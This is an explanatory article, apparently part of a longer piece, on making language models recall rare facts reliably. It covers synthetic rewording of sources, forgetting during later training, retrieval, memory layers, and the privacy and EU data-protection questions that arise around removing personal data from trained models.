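The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in an opinion that AI models trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous and that authorities should assess each case. According to a summary by Odia Kagan of the law firm Fox Rothschild, authorities that find unlawful processing can order a developer to delete certain people's data, the whole dataset or the model itself, if the measure is proportionate.

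In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted draft guidelines on collecting web data for generative AI and opened them for consultation. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* explains that opt-out tools and measures against memorisation would count in a developer's favour when authorities weigh the developer's interests against those of the people in the data.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft guidelines, argues that a developer can't remove one person's data from a trained model and can only filter its output, which the guidelines acknowledge has limits. This is true of current approximate removal methods, which can't guarantee that the data is gone. Retraining from scratch without the data does remove it, but is very expensive. Some developers may eventually have a cheaper option. *Natively Unlearnable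 Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that keep knowledge from a given source in a part that developers can switch off. On a test of Harry Potter knowledge, a model with that part switched off matched one retrained without the books, though those books contain far more text than one obituary.

The commentary also assumes that the model has absorbed the data, which may not be true of an address that appeared only once in training. Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues point out in *Models in the dark* (2026) that data protection law treats data as either deleted or not deleted. An address whose log-probability is 0.2 higher because the model was trained on it doesn't fit either category.

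## Ways to make rare facts reliable

If a person's birth date appears in only one obituary, a developer can help a model get it right by training the model on many reworded versions of the obituary, letting it look the date up when someone asks, or giving it a separate store for facts. Other methods help less. Upweighting repeats the obituary without varying its wording, reasoning before answering helps mainly with facts the model has already stored, and an abstention threshold can only replace a wrong date with "I don't know".

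### Rewording the source

Synthetic continued pretraining means having a language model write many new texts from a few documents, then training on those texts. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) introduced a two-step version called EntiGraph. A language model first lists the people, places, concepts and other entities in a document. It then writes a text about how the entities in each pair and each group of three are related. If the obituary yields eight entities, including the birth date, the model writes 84 texts, one for each of the 28 pairs and 56 groups of three. The birth date is one of the entities chosen for 28 of these texts.

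Rare facts can be made more reliable by training on synthetic texts that restate them in different orders and contexts, without adding new facts. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo and a method called EntiGraph to turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. They trained Llama 3 8B on the result and tested it with four-option questions, without showing it the sources. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, or from about 19% to 42% after correcting for random guessing. Training on the original texts alone slightly lowered accuracy, and simple rephrasing helped much less than EntiGraph.

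Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to rewrite each document. It first proposes ways to study that particular document, such as putting events on a timeline or writing a quiz. It then applies each one separately, and the developer trains on the results. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 difficult questions that Wikipedia can answer:

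| Training on the relevant Wikipedia pages | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Original pages, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Active Reading, general study strategies | 63% |
| Active Reading, strategies for a trivia contest | 66% |
| None, but with the pages in the prompt | 66% |

A 70-billion-parameter model with the pages in its prompt scored 91%, so the last row is not an upper limit. Each rewriting method produced roughly 4 billion words, more than a million for every test question. Llama had probably seen these facts several times in pretraining, so the gains may be smaller for a fact like Varnham's birth date.

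Recall fell when Lin and colleagues added more documents. They largely solved this with a higher learning rate and more ordinary pretraining text, then applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles. This produced 1 trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. They trained the model on 8 trillion tokens, more than half as many as in Llama 3's original pretraining, and half of the 8 trillion were ordinary text. The model's score on the full SimpleQA test, the source of the 3,449 questions, rose from 7% to 23.5%. That beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama's 17%, but the trained model's scores fell by 6 points on mathematics tests and 9 points on coding tests.

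The choice of rewriting method may matter less than the amount of text. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used seven fixed prompts, for things like a mind map, a case study or a teacher's explanation, to expand 200 Wikipedia passages to 4,000 times their original length. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the result answered 91.3% of questions correctly without the passages, almost the same score as the original model got with them. With the same number of tokens, Active Reading reached 90.3% and plain rephrasing 86.9%.

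*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy levelled off below that of retrieval when models were trained on only generated documents or only generated questions and answers. Training on a mixture of the two did slightly better than retrieval. Larger models needed less text to match retrieval. By the fitted trend, a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times as much text as the original, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need 813 times as much. *KItCAT* (2026) reports further gains from corrupting some of the input during training.

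Rewording at EntiGraph's ratio of 350 to 1 turns a 400-token obituary into 140,000 tokens, which cost very little to produce and train on. The same ratio would turn a 15-trillion-token corpus into more than 5,000 trillion tokens, so developers can reword only a small selection of documents. To include Varnham's obituary, they would have to guess that someone will ask about her.

### Keeping the fact during later training

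A model that has learned Varnham's birth date can lose it when it learns something else. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 20 invented facts, one after another. They trained one version on the same statement of each fact, repeated in two formats, and another on 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the first version correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts, and the second answered 46%. With a different set of facts, the results were 3% and 37%.

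The researchers then tested whether the wording of the old fact or of the later ones made the difference. They trained the model on one fact, followed by ten others, and measured accuracy on the first:

| Training on the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples of the first fact did nothing to protect it from later training. One possible reason is that repeated statements changed the weights more than varied examples did, a difference O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for. Rewording Varnham's obituary would help the model learn her birth date, but whether the model remembered it would depend on how the developer trained the model afterwards. Even with varied examples, the average score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following had dropped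 from 81% to 62% after 20 facts.

Some facts that a model seems to have lost are only temporarily inaccessible. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. A model represents similar facts in similar ways, so early training on new facts shifts its internal states for old and new facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The model then favours the new answers over the old ones, even though the differences between the old facts are still intact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this shared shift makes the new facts harder to tell apart, and further training reverses it. Meanwhile, smaller changes to individual facts accumulate and cause lasting forgetting.

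When OLMo 2 1B was trained on facts about invented people, its recall of facts it already knew collapsed, recovered without further training on them, and then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall didn't recover. The type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the weight change that the new facts had in common stayed useful and training never reversed it. In both cases, removing the largest component of each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts.

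Such a shared push may explain why O'Neill and colleagues' model often answered questions about old facts with newer ones, even though it kept much of its gain in log-probability on the old facts. But the OLMo model could answer questions about the old facts before the new training began. If a model has kept only a faint trace of Varnham's birth date, undoing the push wouldn't produce the date.

### Looking the fact up

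A retrieval system divides its sources into passages, ranks them by how well they match the question, and puts the best ones in the model's prompt. Term-matching systems such as BM25 favour passages that share the question's words, especially uncommon ones. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors (lists of numbers), then compare the vectors. They can match passages that use different words, but they often confuse rare names. For example, the dense retriever Contriever returned a passage about John X of Antioch when asked where Pope John XIX was born.

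In *RPDR*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the retriever Contriever to handle such names better. They generated questions about little-known Wikipedia subjects and had Contriever turn each one into a vector. A second model then tried to reconstruct the question from the vector. The researchers kept the questions it could reconstruct for training, because their vectors had preserved the details of the name. They expected these questions to be easier for Contriever to learn from.

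They tested the result on PopQA questions about their rarest group of subjects, with GPT-3.5 writing the answers:

| Retriever | Answer appears in the top ten passages | GPT-3.5 answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.7% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 29.7% |
| BM25 | 62.6% | 30.5% |
| RPDR | 74.5% | 41.4% |

Most of the retrieval gain came from training on rare names rather than from the selection step. Training Contriever on randomly chosen questions about little-known subjects raised its retrieval score from 52.3% to 66.8%, compared with 74.5% for RPDR. Sending each question to whichever of RPDR or BM25 seemed better suited to it raised the score to 79.1%. In a sample of 50 failures, 72% involved names with unusual spellings or characters, for which Zhang and colleagues recommend term matching. The subjects had frequencies of 10 to 100, so the test doesn't cover people whom the sources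 mention only once.

A model can find the right passage and still answer incorrectly. Stronger models appear to make better use of a source. In Yang and colleagues' tests, providing the relevant article raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 45% to 73% and GPT-4's from 51% to 86%. Both models are far weaker than those of late 2026, so these figures can't show how much search helps now. But without search, a model that hasn't retained Varnham's birth date can only guess it, so almost all of its accuracy on that question would have to come from search.

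Retrieval can also make answers worse. Adding passages retrieved by BM25 lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions about PopQA's most frequent subjects from 50% to 43%, presumably because irrelevant passages led to wrong answers on questions it could answer correctly without them.

### When the only source is wrong

Suppose the newspaper misprinted Varnham's birth year as 1913. A good retriever would find the obituary, and the model would repeat the error. Rewording the obituary would produce dozens of texts with the same wrong year. If the model gave 1913 from memory and a search also returned 1913, the match wouldn't confirm the year, because both answers came from the same obituary.

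The rest of the page may expose the error. If the obituary gives Varnham's age as 93 when she died in June 2024, she can't have been born in 1913. Without such a clue, the model can't correct the date, but its answer can attribute the date to a single obituary. Retrieval makes this easier because the passage can include its source. If the newspaper prints a correction, the developer can replace one page in the search index, whereas a model trained on the reworded texts would need more training.

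### Separate stores for facts

A memory layer replaces one of a model's feed-forward layers with a large table of trainable slots. For each token, the model compares its internal state with the slots' keys, selects the best matches and combines their stored values. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a table of a million slots in a 1.3-billion-parameter model. To teach it a new fact, they updated only the 500 slots with the highest scores on

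score = (share of the batch's lookups that use the slot) × ln[(*B* + 1)/(*b* + 1)]

Here *B* is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and *b* is the number of those batches that use the slot. With *B* = 1,000, the logarithm is 6.9 for a slot that none of the batches use and 0.1 for one that 900 of them use. Learning Varnham's birth date would therefore mostly change slots specific to her, rather than slots that help the model write any sentence about a birth.

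The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, using a batch of paraphrases for each. Its score on a separate general-knowledge test fell by 11%. A standard model's score fell by 89% when they updated all its weights and by 71% when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The memory model also learned more of the new facts. But it still needed paraphrases, so a memory layer helps more with keeping old knowledge than with learning a fact from a single source. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to already pretrained models and also reports little forgetting.

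Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, pretrained language models with separate blocks of weights for different topics. They sorted 3.2 billion web documents into a four-level tree of topics, with 65,536 at the finest level. Each document updates the main model and the blocks for its own topics, so text on unrelated subjects can't overwrite those blocks. They tested the design on the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the fifth of elements that appear least often in the training data, a 1.4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17% to 83% when it could fetch memory blocks about a tenth of its size.

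The blocks add capacity as well as separation, which may account for part of the gain. Even obscure elements also appear on many web pages. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that developers could remove private data by deleting its block, but each of the finest topics covers about 49,000 documents on average. Deleting the block that holds Varnham's obituary would also remove knowledge from the other documents in its topic, and the main model might still have learned some of the obituary.

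### Reliability and extraction

Each additional version of a fact makes it easier to recall and, if it is private, easier to extract. After training on varied biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li's model could answer questions that gave only a person's name. This ability would help users find Varnham's birth date, but it would also let anyone who knew her niece's name obtain the email address. Rewording may prevent word-for-word copying of the obituary, but every version that includes the address still states it in full. Each extra version also weakens the protection from differential privacy. The rewording experiments measured accuracy rather than extraction, so they don't show how quickly the risk grows.

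For stable public facts that many people need, such as those in a reference work, rewording and retrieval work well together. In Yang and colleagues' tests, retrieval alone gave 60.4% accuracy, and retrieval with an EntiGraph-trained model gave 62.6%. Han and colleagues found a larger benefit, with an average relative improvement of 9.1% over retrieval alone.

Private details should stay out of the training data. If an organisation needs a model to use them, it can keep them in a database that checks who is asking before it returns anything. An open search index without that check could reveal a person's address more reliably than a model that had read it once.

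Retrieval is also better for facts that change, such as the name of a school's head teacher. The developer can update one entry, whereas a model trained on hundreds of rewordings of the old fact would need enough new training to outweigh them, which could damage its other knowledge.

Varnham's birth date is public and won't change, but few people will ever ask for it. It makes more sense for a model to look the date up than to be trained on it, provided the model tells the user when the search finds nothing.
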